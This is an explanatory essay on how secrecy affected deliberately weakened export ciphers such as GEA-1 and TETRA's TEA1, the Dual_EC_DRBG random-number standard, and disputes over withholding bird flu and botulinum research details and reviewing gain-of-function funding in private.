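European engineers also had to design ciphers that governments would let companies export. In the 1990s, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which sets standards for phones and radios, designed one cipher for mobile internet connections and another for police and industrial radios, and kept both designs secret. Each had an effective key much shorter than the advertised one. Outsiders first publicly broke the mobile internet cipher 13 years after its design, and exposed the radio cipher 28 years after the radio standard appeared.

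### What a shorter key costs

An attacker who can test *g* keys a second needs 2ⁿ/*g* seconds to try every *n*-bit key, and on average finds the right one in half that time. The table assumes that *g* is one billion.

| Effective key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4 seconds |
| 40 bits | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 585 years |
| 80 bits | 38 million years |

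Attackers can also divide the work among many machines. A thousand machines at this speed would try every 56-bit key in about 20 hours, but would still need 38,000 years to try every 80-bit key.

### GEA-1, a phone cipher

The GEA-1 cipher protected data between a phone and the nearest base station under GPRS, the system that gave many people their first mobile internet connection. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) describes its origins. Six organisations spent 429 working days on the cipher in 1998. ETSI published a report on the work but not the cipher itself. The report gave the key length as 64 bits, required the cipher to be "generally exportable", and concluded that it protected users adequately against eavesdropping.

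The cipher mixes the key with some public numbers to make a 64-bit string, then uses it to fill three registers, A, B and C, which hold 31, 32 and 33 bits. The filling procedure allows only 2⁴⁰ possible starting states for A and C combined, although they hold 64 bits and ought to have about 2⁶⁴. An attacker can therefore try them all and look up the matching state of B in a table prepared beforehand. Beierle and colleagues recovered the starting state in 25 minutes on a cluster of four processors.

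To test whether this could be an accident, they replaced the wiring of A and C with random alternatives a million times. In 99.8 per cent of the trials the two registers lost fewer than 5 bits, and they never lost more than 9, whereas GEA-1 loses 24. Each additional lost bit was about four times rarer than the one before. If that pattern continued, a loss of 24 bits would happen by chance about once in 200 trillion designs. The extrapolation is crude, but it would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to make an accident plausible. Amzaleg and Dinur, in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, also presume that the designers hid the weakness on purpose.

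It is less clear which law demanded 40 bits. A French decree of 1998 let people use and import encryption without permission if an attacker could find the key in 2⁴⁰ trials. But that exemption did not cover exports, and the decree had a separate one for ordinary mobile phones. ETSI's requirements didn't specify which restrictions GEA-1 had to satisfy. Still, 40 bits was a familiar limit. A5/2, a cipher for mobile phone calls, also had 40 effective bits in a 64-bit key, according to *On Security Research Towards Future Mobile Network Generations* (2017).

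### A ban that nobody tested

Two researchers, Nohl and Melette, reverse-engineered GEA-1 and in 2011 broke it on stage in under 15 minutes. They did not release the full design or details of their attack. In 2013 ETSI prohibited phone makers from including GEA-1 in their phones. Beierle and colleagues could explain the weakness only after an anonymous source gave them the design. They checked it against published test data and commercial phones.

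The researchers also tested six phones released between 2016 and 2018, including the iPhone 8 and the Samsung Galaxy S9, and all six still supported GEA-1. The ban on GEA-1 was public, and anyone with the right radio equipment could have checked whether a phone complied. But the industry's certification scheme had no test for compliance until January 2021, after the researchers had reported the problem.

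By then the practical danger was fairly small. Beierle and colleagues cite a survey of 100 mobile operators in which none used GEA-1, though 38 preferred no encryption. Phones that still supported GEA-1 were nonetheless a risk, because under some conditions a fake base station could make them switch to it and expose the key of an earlier, better-protected session.

Secrecy also hid an apparently accidental weakness in the successor, GEA-2, which ETSI designed about a year after GEA-1, when export rules had eased. Beierle and colleagues found no deliberate flaw in it, but could break it with work equivalent to about 2⁴⁵ encryptions instead of 2⁶⁴. The attack is much harder to carry out than the one on GEA-1, since it needs 1,600 bytes of known text and would have taken about four months on their computers. After they reported it, ETSI decided that future phones should not support GEA-2 either,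 according to Ruhr University Bochum (2021).

### TEA1, a radio cipher

TETRA is a radio standard for police, emergency services, armed forces, railways, pipelines and power grids. ETSI issued it in 1995, according to *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023), a presentation by the Dutch security company Midnight Blue. The standard had four ciphers. ETSI reserved TEA2 for European emergency services and TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere. It approved TEA1 and TEA4 for general use, though TEA4 was little used. Some police and military forces outside Europe also relied on TEA1.

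Most of the standard was public, but ETSI showed the ciphers only to approved parties such as radio manufacturers, who had to sign a confidentiality agreement and protect their products against reverse engineering. In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) describe how they extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio they had bought. They found flaws that let them run their own programs on the radio, then used tiny differences in how long its chip took to decrypt data to work out the key protecting the cipher code.

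TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits and uses only the compressed key from then on. Meijer and colleagues tried every possible compressed key in about 52 seconds on one graphics card, at about 83 million guesses a second. An eavesdropper could record traffic and decrypt it later, and could also encrypt forged messages.

Many people already knew about the reduction. One of the developers told the website Crypto Museum that it was mandatory for export approval and clearly visible in the specification, which manufacturers could read. A leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006, about Italian radios for Iran, described the encryption as "less than 40-bits", according to Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have A Backdoor Hidden In Encrypted Police And Military Radios* (2023). Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same flaw, but did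 not intend to publish it. Nobody was obliged to tell the customers, who most needed to know.

Midnight Blue also waited 19 months to publish its findings. It informed the Dutch cybersecurity agency in December 2021 and went public in July 2023, after manufacturers had had time to prepare updates for some of the flaws. That is a long delay by the standards of ordinary software, but radios are slow to update, and the delay was temporary, unlike ETSI's secrecy.

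### ETSI's defence

ETSI (2023) replied that export controls determined the strength of its encryption and that it did not consider the result a "backdoor". It said it knew of no attacks on working networks. It advised users to add end-to-end encryption, which keeps a message encrypted from sender to recipient, and pointed to three new ciphers, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, that it had released to manufacturers.

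In the journalist Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, agreed that the reduction was a condition of export. He said of the key that "if it had 80 bits of entropy, it wouldn't be exportable". According to Murgatroyd, even the ETSI group responsible for TETRA learned of the reduction only when the designers delivered the cipher. An ETSI spokeswoman said that manufacturers knew and could have advised their customers.

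The export argument reasonably explains why TEA1 was weak. Governments had refused some manufacturers permission to sell the stronger TEA3 abroad, so a weak cipher may sometimes have been the only one they could sell. But the argument does not explain why buyers had to believe they were getting 80 bits. Export law limited the strength of the product, and ETSI could have disclosed the effective key length without revealing the design. When Zetter raised this with Murgatroyd, he replied that the algorithms were private and conceded that customers would find it difficult to judge the security of a private algorithm.

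He also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. That can't be right, because a machine broke DES in 1998, and DES has nearly 17 million times as many possible keys as a 32-bit cipher. Midnight Blue showed this more directly by breaking TEA1 on a laptop from 1998, according to Crypto Museum.

Murgatroyd had a stronger case in saying that much of the trouble lay in the public part of the standard. One of the two most serious flaws was there, and it let an attacker with a fake base station trick a radio into reusing old encryption, whichever cipher the radio used. The flaw had been public for many years, but nobody had reported it. Meijer and colleagues agree that outsiders could have found it without seeing the ciphers. They suspect that the general secrecy around TETRA discouraged people from looking, and note that the equipment was hard to obtain for testing.

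### Opening the TETRA ciphers

Governments had strongly recommended that ETSI keep the new ciphers secret too, and ETSI still planned to when Murgatroyd spoke to Zetter. Within months, in October 2023, its committee agreed unanimously to release all the TETRA ciphers, old and new. ETSI (2023) explained that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a cipher is widely deployed, which is essentially what its critics had argued. Midnight Blue had already published three of the four old ciphers, so releasing the old ones gave up little secrecy, but nobody had forced ETSI to release the new ones.

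ETSI's *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specification; Part 2* (2024) contains the new ciphers. TEA5, for example, takes a 192-bit key and relies mainly on Rijndael, the public cipher behind the main American encryption standard. Outsiders had been trying to break Rijndael for more than two decades when TEA5's designers used it.

Outsiders used the release almost immediately. In *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, Alich, Askeland and colleagues (2024) describe TEA1, TEA4 and TEA7 as obviously weakened. TEA4's 80-bit key has only 56 effective bits. TEA7 is one of the replacement ciphers, so ETSI designed another weakened cipher while dealing with the consequences of the first. Buyers can now at least find out that TEA7 is weakened before they choose it.

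Alich and colleagues concentrated on TEA3 because Midnight Blue had noticed an oddity in its lookup table, where two different inputs give the same output. Murgatroyd had asked British government cryptographers about this, who assured him, without giving details, that it was harmless. Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Ruhr University Bochum and one of the paper's co-authors, had told Zetter that the table was very poorly done but that his team could see no way to exploit it. The two judgements agree, but other cryptographers have been able to check Leander's since the release.

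ETSI's decision to publish its own ciphers did not cover the end-to-end encryption it had advised adding. ETSI had only issued guidelines for that layer, and companies sold their own secret versions, which Meijer and colleagues had said in 2023 they could not vouch for. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) reports that Midnight Blue presented new flaws at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. One version of the end-to-end encryption cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits, according to iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*, which says that intelligence agencies and special forces use this kind of protection. Midnight Blue found the reduction by reverse-engineering a radio from the manufacturer Sepura. A press report quoted in Schneier's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* says it is unclear who uses this version or whether they know about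 the weakness.

### Export modes on the open web

Export rules also damaged public standards. In *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2*, Leurent (2022) mentions the export modes of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, as a parallel to GEA-1. A browser and a server begin a connection by agreeing on an encryption method, and in the 1990s the options included deliberately weak ones so that exported software could use them. Anyone could find these methods and their short key lengths in the standard.

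Many web servers still accepted the weak modes long after the United States relaxed its rules in 2000. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that took advantage of this. In both, an attacker positioned between a browser and a server tampered with the opening negotiation so that the two used an export-strength key, which the attacker could then break. The attacks could work even on a modern browser that had never asked for weak encryption. FREAK also depended on browsers wrongly accepting the weak key, whereas Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol itself.

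Because the designs were open, researchers could scan the web, count the servers that still accepted export modes and watch the number fall as operators disabled those modes. Nobody outside the TETRA industry could do the same for TEA1. But even with open designs, operators had left a known weakness in place for the previous 15 years, since an old mode is easy to leave on when it causes no visible trouble.

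### A suspected back door in a published standard

Dual_EC_DRBG is an even clearer example of people seeing a problem and leaving it in place. It generates the random numbers from which computers make keys. NIST published it in a standard in 2006, with the NSA's involvement. The method relies on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, and the standard did not explain how they were chosen.

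In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out what that omission could mean. Whoever picked the points could have picked them so that

*P* = *dQ*

for some secret number *d*. Outsiders cannot feasibly calculate *d* from *P* and *Q*. But a person who knew it could take a short stretch of the generator's output, work out its internal state and predict the numbers that followed, along with any keys made from them. Shumow and Ferguson did not claim that anybody had kept such a number. They showed that the standard allowed it, and users had no way to rule it out.

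This outside scrutiny came quickly but had very little effect. NIST kept the method in its standard, and RSA Security kept it as the default in a software toolkit that other developers built into their products. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had planted a back door. NIST then advised against using the method, and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. Nobody has publicly produced the original *d*, so the back door is still strongly suspected but not proven.

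### Discovery and withdrawal dates

| Design | Public from the start? | Designed or issued | Weakness made public | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 | No | 1998 | 2011 (attack shown), 2021 (explained) | Banned from phones in 2013, but still in phones from 2018 |
| GEA-2 | No | About 1999 | 2021 | ETSI decided in 2021 to remove it from future phones |
| TEA1 | No | By 1995 | 2023 | Still in ETSI's specification in 2025 |
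| Export modes of TLS | Yes | 1990s | Known from the start; FREAK and Logjam in 2015 | Widely switched off after the 2015 attacks |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Yes | 2006 | 2007 | 2014 |

The weaknesses in the secret designs stayed hidden for 13 to 28 years, while outsiders identified the main weakness of each public design within about a year. DES, whose short key length was published, fits this pattern. The comparison is suggestive, but the sample is not fair. All five designs were included because they turned out to be weak, and Skipjack, which was also secret, has no known deliberate flaw. Researchers may also have picked GEA-1 and TEA1 because they already suspected a weakness.

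The public designs did much less well on withdrawal. Dual_EC_DRBG lasted seven years after the warning, and the export modes lasted about 15 years after the end of the American rules that had made them useful. ETSI's *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specifications; Part 1* (2025) still specifies TEA1. Withdrawing it may take longer than either, because a network that wants to change ciphers has to update or replace every radio, and old and new radios have no secure way to work together in the meantime.

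## Bird flu papers and a botulinum gene sequence withheld from publication

Late in 2011 an American advisory board asked two scientific journals to remove details from papers on bird flu, fearing that somebody could use them to start a pandemic. Both papers came out the following year with their methods and data. In 2013 researchers at a Californian laboratory withheld the gene sequence of what they believed was a new and untreatable botulinum toxin, and this time the journal that published the work agreed to leave it out. When other scientists finally obtained the bacterium that makes the toxin, they found that an antitoxin in the US government's stockpile worked against it.

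In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (2013), Casadevall, Enquist and four colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier life science paper from which anyone had removed data over security concerns.

### The request to cut the bird flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but by early 2012 about 59 per cent of those known to have caught it had died. It did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each created a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use to predict how a virus will spread among people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both studies.

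*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) reports that Fouchier described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011. His main result was therefore already known when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, reviewed his manuscript and Kawaoka's that autumn. Fouchier had submitted his to *Science* and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*. On 30 November the board asked *Science* to delete details of the methods and the mutations, according to Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish* (2011). The government passed the board's recommendations on to both journals but could not make them comply.

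The board's explanation appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The board's members agreed unanimously that the journals should publish the conclusion, so that governments could prepare for such a virus, but leave out the details a malicious reader would need to repeat the experiments. But health officials wanted some of those details, because knowing the mutations might help them recognise a dangerous strain in birds. The government said it was working on a way to give secure access to people with a legitimate need.

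On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced that they would stop the most contentious experiments for 60 days. In February, 22 experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting extended the pause and favoured publishing the full results later, according to *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP. The pause lasted a year, until 40 researchers declared it over in January 2013, according to CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*.

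### Why the details could not go to selected readers

Nobody built the promised access system in time. Someone would have had to hold the full papers, decide which scientists and officials qualified, and deal with anyone who passed the details on. Choosing who would decide was also politically awkward. The WHO's flu surveillance network had supplied the researchers' virus samples, and under a 2011 agreement, countries that shared viruses were supposed to share in the benefits. Health officials in the affected countries might well have resented asking Washington for permission to read the results.

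The law was another obstacle. Casadevall and colleagues report that the board learned redaction was not feasible, partly because export controls required the journals to publish all the methods and results or none. American export rules generally exempt publicly available research but can apply to details sent privately to selected foreigners. The government could have classified the papers instead, but that might have shut out many researchers who needed them. Board member David Relman later wrote that policymakers had lacked any other mechanism for limited distribution, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. In the 1980s, by contrast, American cryptographers could send their papers to an agency and appeal to a committee.

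The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between mammals. They also thought the results could help surveillance, and worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information.

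The minority concluded from the same manuscript that Fouchier's modified viruses seemed as harmful as the original strain. They doubted that surveillance would benefit soon, because existing systems could not detect a highly transmissible flu before it had spread.

When the board reversed itself, it had considered clearer manuscripts, new information about the virus in the wild and a classified briefing, as well as the impracticality of redaction. Outsiders could not see all of this evidence, so they can't tell how much each reason counted. The board still called an access system a "critical need", and it wanted officials to identify risky research long before anyone wrote a paper. Later funding rules included this early identification.

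Scientists had still not agreed on how to do this 13 years later. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience recalled the review of a report on weaknesses in DNA order screening. The reviewers disagreed widely about the risk, and he found that the most cautious can have outsized influence because authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied.

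### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government, unlike the American board, had the legal power to require an export licence, and it told Fouchier that he needed one before he could send his work abroad for publication. He applied under protest. On 27 April 2012 the responsible minister told parliament in a letter, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, Agriculture and Innovation, 2012), that he had decided to grant the licence. He had taken the American board's positive advice into account, so the licence was not a wholly independent second opinion. *Science* published the paper in June.

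Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court anyway, on principle. In September 2013 a district court ruled that the government was right to require a licence for two of his papers, according to Pandemic Information News' *Flu Researcher Ron Fouchier Loses Legal Fight Over H5N1 Studies* (2013). The judges held that publishing without one would have broken European rules on the spread of biological weapons, as DutchNews.nl's *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reports. The ruling did not bind higher courts. The licence requirement let officials stop publication, but it did not help them get the details of blocked papers to health agencies.

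### The claim that no antitoxin worked

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, paralyses its victims and is the most poisonous substance known. Scientists had identified seven types, A to G, the last in 1970, and doctors had antitoxins for all seven. *A Novel Strain of Clostridium botulinum*, by Barash and Arnon of the California Department of Public Health, described a strain from a sick baby that made type B toxin and a second toxin. None of the existing antitoxins neutralised the second toxin in the standard test on mice, so Barash and Arnon called it type H. The strain was natural, so this was not gain-of-function research, but the argument about publishing was much the same.

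Stephen Arnon and his co-authors left the gene sequence out of both their papers, which appeared online in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* on 7 October 2013. They feared that somebody could use it to make the toxin before an antitoxin existed, and they planned to publish the sequence once there was one. The journal waived its rule that authors must put such sequences in a public database. David Hooper, its deputy editor, said the discovery was important enough to announce without the sequence. According to *Scientific American*, a California health official said that many partners would be needed to develop an antitoxin and that even partial publication would speed their work.

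Fouchier, who had recently been through his own publication dispute, thought the botulinum researchers could have waited for the antitoxin before publishing. "Why rush now?" he asked the reporter Helen Branswell. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) quotes similar advice from one of the journal's reviewers, who suggested waiting a year or two and then publishing everything, since the paper had "little value" to medicine or biodefence without the sequence. The reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky.

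The partial publication won influential praise at first. Casadevall and colleagues called it an example of responsible publishing. They had all helped write the board's explanation of its bird flu advice, and they also asked who would count as a responsible scientist and how such people would get the data. The bird flu plan had failed over the same questions.

A commentary in the journal told readers that the US government had approved the arrangement. Korch (2014), an official at the Department of Health and Human Services, corrected this in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, explaining that the government had not seen the manuscripts, had no power to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The Californian department also admitted that it had wrongly told journalists that federal agencies were behind the decision.

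### Who asked for the strain

Federal officials had wanted the strain itself. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for it in 2011. At a meeting on 29 May 2012, officials from several agencies asked again, to find out whether the stockpiled antitoxins and the vaccines in development would work against it. That September an NIH official, Michael Kurilla, wrote to Arnon that he would "simply declare defeat" if there were only more talk and letters. The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

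Arnon also turned down other specialists. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School told NPR that when he asked for the sequence, Arnon advised him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied the toxins for 30 years, could not get the sequence either. Arnon worried about hackers and about California's public records law, and his team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information. NPR used that law to obtain the emails that revealed the officials' frustration.

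Leonard Smith, an army scientist and a friend of Arnon's, respected his judgement but wished he had received the strain two years earlier. The Californian department said that it rarely discovered such agents and that, with no immediate threat, it had chosen to proceed carefully. Although that is a fair reason to delay publication, it is a weak reason to delay testing the national stockpile, because testing is most useful before there is a threat.

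### A hybrid toxin

Once the CDC had the strain, its scientists found that the stockpiled antitoxin protected mice. In NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014), CDC official Robert Tauxe explains that the part of the toxin that cuts a protein in the nerve cell resembles type F. The larger part, which the immune system recognises, resembles type A, so antibodies against type A work against it.

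The sequence became public on 11 December 2014 in *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060* (Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues, 2014). Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had sequenced the strain afresh and published the result with Rummel, one of the researchers Arnon had refused. The FDA group already knew from the CDC that type A antitoxin worked, which made release seem less risky. Susan Maslanka of the CDC, with colleagues there and at Wisconsin, published the full correction online in June 2015 and in print in 2016.

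Maslanka told CIDRAP that the Californian team had used an older military antitoxin, which may have been less potent, though she called this "just my guess". The original alarm had some basis. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review, says that existing antitoxins neutralise the hybrid much less efficiently than the standard toxins. A 2019 paper, *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, acknowledges that type A antitoxin works but still describes implications for existing countermeasures. However, the claim that had justified the secrecy, that no antitoxin worked, was wrong.

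### What delayed the correction

AMICOR's *As new botulism threat implodes, more questions* (2015), a repost of a *Science* news story, says that many people in the field thought the episode could have ended much earlier if Arnon had shared the strain. The dates support this view, and they suggest that the delay came mostly from the missing strain, not the missing sequence. The CDC had already been asking for the strain for about two years when the papers appeared, so nothing the journal published or withheld could have caused that part of the delay. After the strain arrived, the CDC answered the main question within 11 months, and the FDA worked out the sequence itself.

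If Arnon had handed over the strain straight after the meeting in May 2012, and the CDC had worked at the same pace, the CDC would have had its answer by about April 2013, six months before the "type H" papers came out. This estimate is rough, because the publicity may have made the CDC work faster, and a test with the older antitoxin might have repeated the original mistake.

The sequence would still have helped researchers get around Arnon's refusal. Johnson told NPR that his laboratory could have used the genetic material to produce the toxin and study it definitively. Rummel said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories elsewhere diagnose patients poisoned by the toxin.

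But reading the sequence would probably not have settled the matter, because the discoverers had all of it and still misjudged the toxin. In Dover, Barash and colleagues (2014), *Molecular characterization of a novel botulinum neurotoxin type H gene*, they reported that one part looked like type A but described that part as "nonneutralizing". Johnson (2014), *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, came close to the right answer without the sequence. He argued from the published results that the toxin was mainly a hybrid of types A and F, though he could not prove this without the toxin. He also questioned whether anyone had checked that the antitoxins in the original tests were effective.

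Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB and one of the six scientists who had praised the journal, drew a similar distinction in a 2015 commentary that CIDRAP describes. He still approved of keeping the sequence out of print, but he objected to the slow release of the strain and to withholding the sequence from vetted researchers who could have received it under a confidentiality agreement. He suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date for its release. A third party would have removed a conflict of interest, since Arnon was deciding who could check his own claim.

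### Disputed forecasts and a checkable claim

In the bird flu dispute, many people outside the two laboratories had heard the main results or read the manuscripts. This access helped, because the researchers clarified their work at the WHO meeting in February, which led to better papers, but it didn't produce agreement. The 18 voting members of the NSABB had the same manuscripts and briefings and still split 12 to 6. They disagreed partly about how dangerous Fouchier's viruses were, but also about two questions no laboratory could test: whether anyone would misuse the work and how soon surveillance would benefit.

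The botulinum dispute depended on whether a stored antitoxin neutralised a toxin, which a specialist laboratory could test in months. The CDC could not run that test until January 2014 because the people who had made the claim controlled the strain. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can get in the way of assessing a risk, and here it left a mistaken reason for secrecy uncorrected. The strain's holders could have shared it with a few more laboratories without telling the world how to make the toxin. The CDC and Johnson's laboratory already worked with botulinum toxins under strict federal security rules, so giving them another strain would have added little danger.

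## Confidential government review of gain-of-function research

The bird flu and botulinum disputes began after the experiments were finished, over what to publish. Since 2014, American officials have tried to judge risky experiments before funding them. Researchers still published approved work, but officials weighed the risks in private. Outsiders usually learned about contested projects from reporters, preprints and records requests.

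### The 2014 funding pause

In June 2014 CDC staff sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed, and may have exposed many workers. A month later FDA researchers found vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes both lapses in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). Neither involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to trust even the best government laboratories to contain a dangerous virus.

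That autumn the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH identified 21 affected projects. In 2016 the NSABB, the advisory board that had reviewed the bird flu papers, concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function work needed extra review. It also wanted public involvement in the policy and oversight of risky work regardless of who funded it. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after three years, as reported in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

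### Three proposals in almost five years

The replacement was a review inside the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, CDC and FDA. An agency that wanted to fund a proposal first had to decide whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one that researchers had made more transmissible or more virulent. If so, it referred the proposal to a departmental group. The group asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method, and whether the laboratory could respond to an accident. The agency did not have to follow the group's recommendation.

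By September 2022, according to GAO, the group had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza. Two were bird flu projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted, and the group let them continue in 2018. It found the third acceptable with extra precautions, but the researchers switched to methods that avoided the risky work. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that the group had reviewed four proposals by July 2025.

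Three proposals is far fewer than the 21 projects affected by the pause. The definition explains some of the gap, since it covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The NIH institute that funds most of this work also offered researchers the option of redesigning a proposal to avoid review. That would be a good result, because the review is meant to discourage dangerous experiments. But staff may also have failed to refer some proposals that needed review. HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated", and an expert told the auditors that it could mean either "more likely than not" or "certain". Outsiders saw no list of the proposals that staff had decided not to refer, so they could not tell how much each explanation mattered.

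### How the 2018 approvals became public

HHS approved, without announcing it, the two bird flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier, the researchers behind the 2011 papers. The public learned of the decision in February 2019 from a reporter at *Science*. The following month, Cushman (2019) reported in *Why The Scientific Debate Over A UW Bird Flu Study* that Kawaoka's laboratory was about to resume work it hoped would lead to an early warning system for pandemics.

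The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, objected in the *Washington Post* on 27 February that the government had published neither the approvals nor its reasons, so nobody outside could judge whether the expected benefits were worth the risk of a pandemic. KFF's *U.S. Government Must Be Transparent, Involve Public Discussion* summarises their article. Lipsitch and Inglesby also doubted that anyone should do the experiments at all, but someone who thought the work essential could still object to the secrecy.

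HHS asked the NSABB how to balance security against openness, and the board discussed the question in January 2020 at a meeting described in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Debating the transparency surrounding risky pathogen research*. The pandemic interrupted this work, and in 2022 HHS changed the assignment to a general review of the rules.

### Officials' reasons for confidentiality

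Officials gave the auditors several reasons for keeping the review private. Staff associated with gain-of-function research had received threats, and the group's chair wanted to protect its members. They also said that rivals could steal ideas from proposals before the researchers had funding, and that reviewers criticise proposals more candidly when they know their comments will stay private.

These are decent reasons for withholding names and unfunded proposals, but they do not explain why HHS withheld the reviewers' qualifications or an account of how the group applied its criteria. NIH publishes how it selects reviewers for ordinary grants, and those reviewers presumably need to be candid too. GAO, which audits for Congress, reported that the secrecy had hampered its audit because it could not establish whether the group had the necessary expertise. Others outside the department were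 unlikely to be able to find out either.

The auditors recommended in 2023 that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish the non-sensitive parts of the process. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, and it had not carried out either one by December 2025.

HHS did share some of the missing information with other officials. In December 2024 its agencies sent the White House the results of their risk reviews for "dual use research of concern", a separate category of research that somebody could misuse, along with the precautions for each project. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins listed in the policy on such research. FDA said it did not publish such information because no rule required it to. Other HHS officials favoured releasing totals, including how many proposals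 the agencies had turned down because of risk. Releasing those totals seems safe, since a count of rejected proposals would not help anyone alter a virus.

### The Boston University preprint

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a preprint about a hybrid coronavirus they had made by putting the Omicron variant's spike protein onto the original Covid-19 virus. The hybrid killed eight of ten infected mice. NIH had helped fund the laboratory, but NIH officials learned of the experiment from the preprint and the press. They asked the university why it had not consulted them. The university replied that NIH money had not paid for the experiment, and that its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved it.

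No federal list covered the Boston hybrid either. CDC regulates certain dangerous pathogens, called select agents, wherever they are and whoever pays for the research. It had left the Covid-19 virus off the list because every hospital laboratory that found the virus in a patient would have had to report it. In November 2021 CDC added hybrids of the Covid-19 virus and the older SARS virus, after an official at one institution volunteered that researchers there were planning an experiment that could enhance the Covid-19 virus. The new rule did not apply to the Boston hybrid because it combined two strains of the Covid-19 virus.

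Regulators and the public learned what the laboratory had done through publication, which also corrected some of the alarm. Newspapers led with the hybrid's 80 per cent death rate in mice, but anyone who opened the preprint could see that the original virus had killed all the mice in the same test. The hybrid was deadlier than Omicron but less deadly than the original virus. However, publication came too late to prevent an accident, because the researchers had already made the hybrid.

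The NSABB was rewriting the definition at the time. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that its draft would extend review to pathogens that spread easily but have a low death rate, such as the virus that causes Covid-19. Lipsitch told them that the draft "makes some important advances and leaves a lot of things unaddressed".

### Records from Wuhan

The records described here show how outsiders obtained information about research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, some of which American taxpayers had funded. They do not settle the dispute over whether Covid-19 began with infected animals or with a laboratory accident.

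Part of it leaked. In 2018 US embassy officials visited the institute and sent two cables to Washington, one of which mentioned a shortage of trained staff. Somebody gave the cables to the *Washington Post* in 2020, and according to *Mother Jones*, the Trump administration used them to support the lab-leak theory. A leaker chooses what to release and when, and two cables from 2018 could not show what happened in the laboratory in late 2019.

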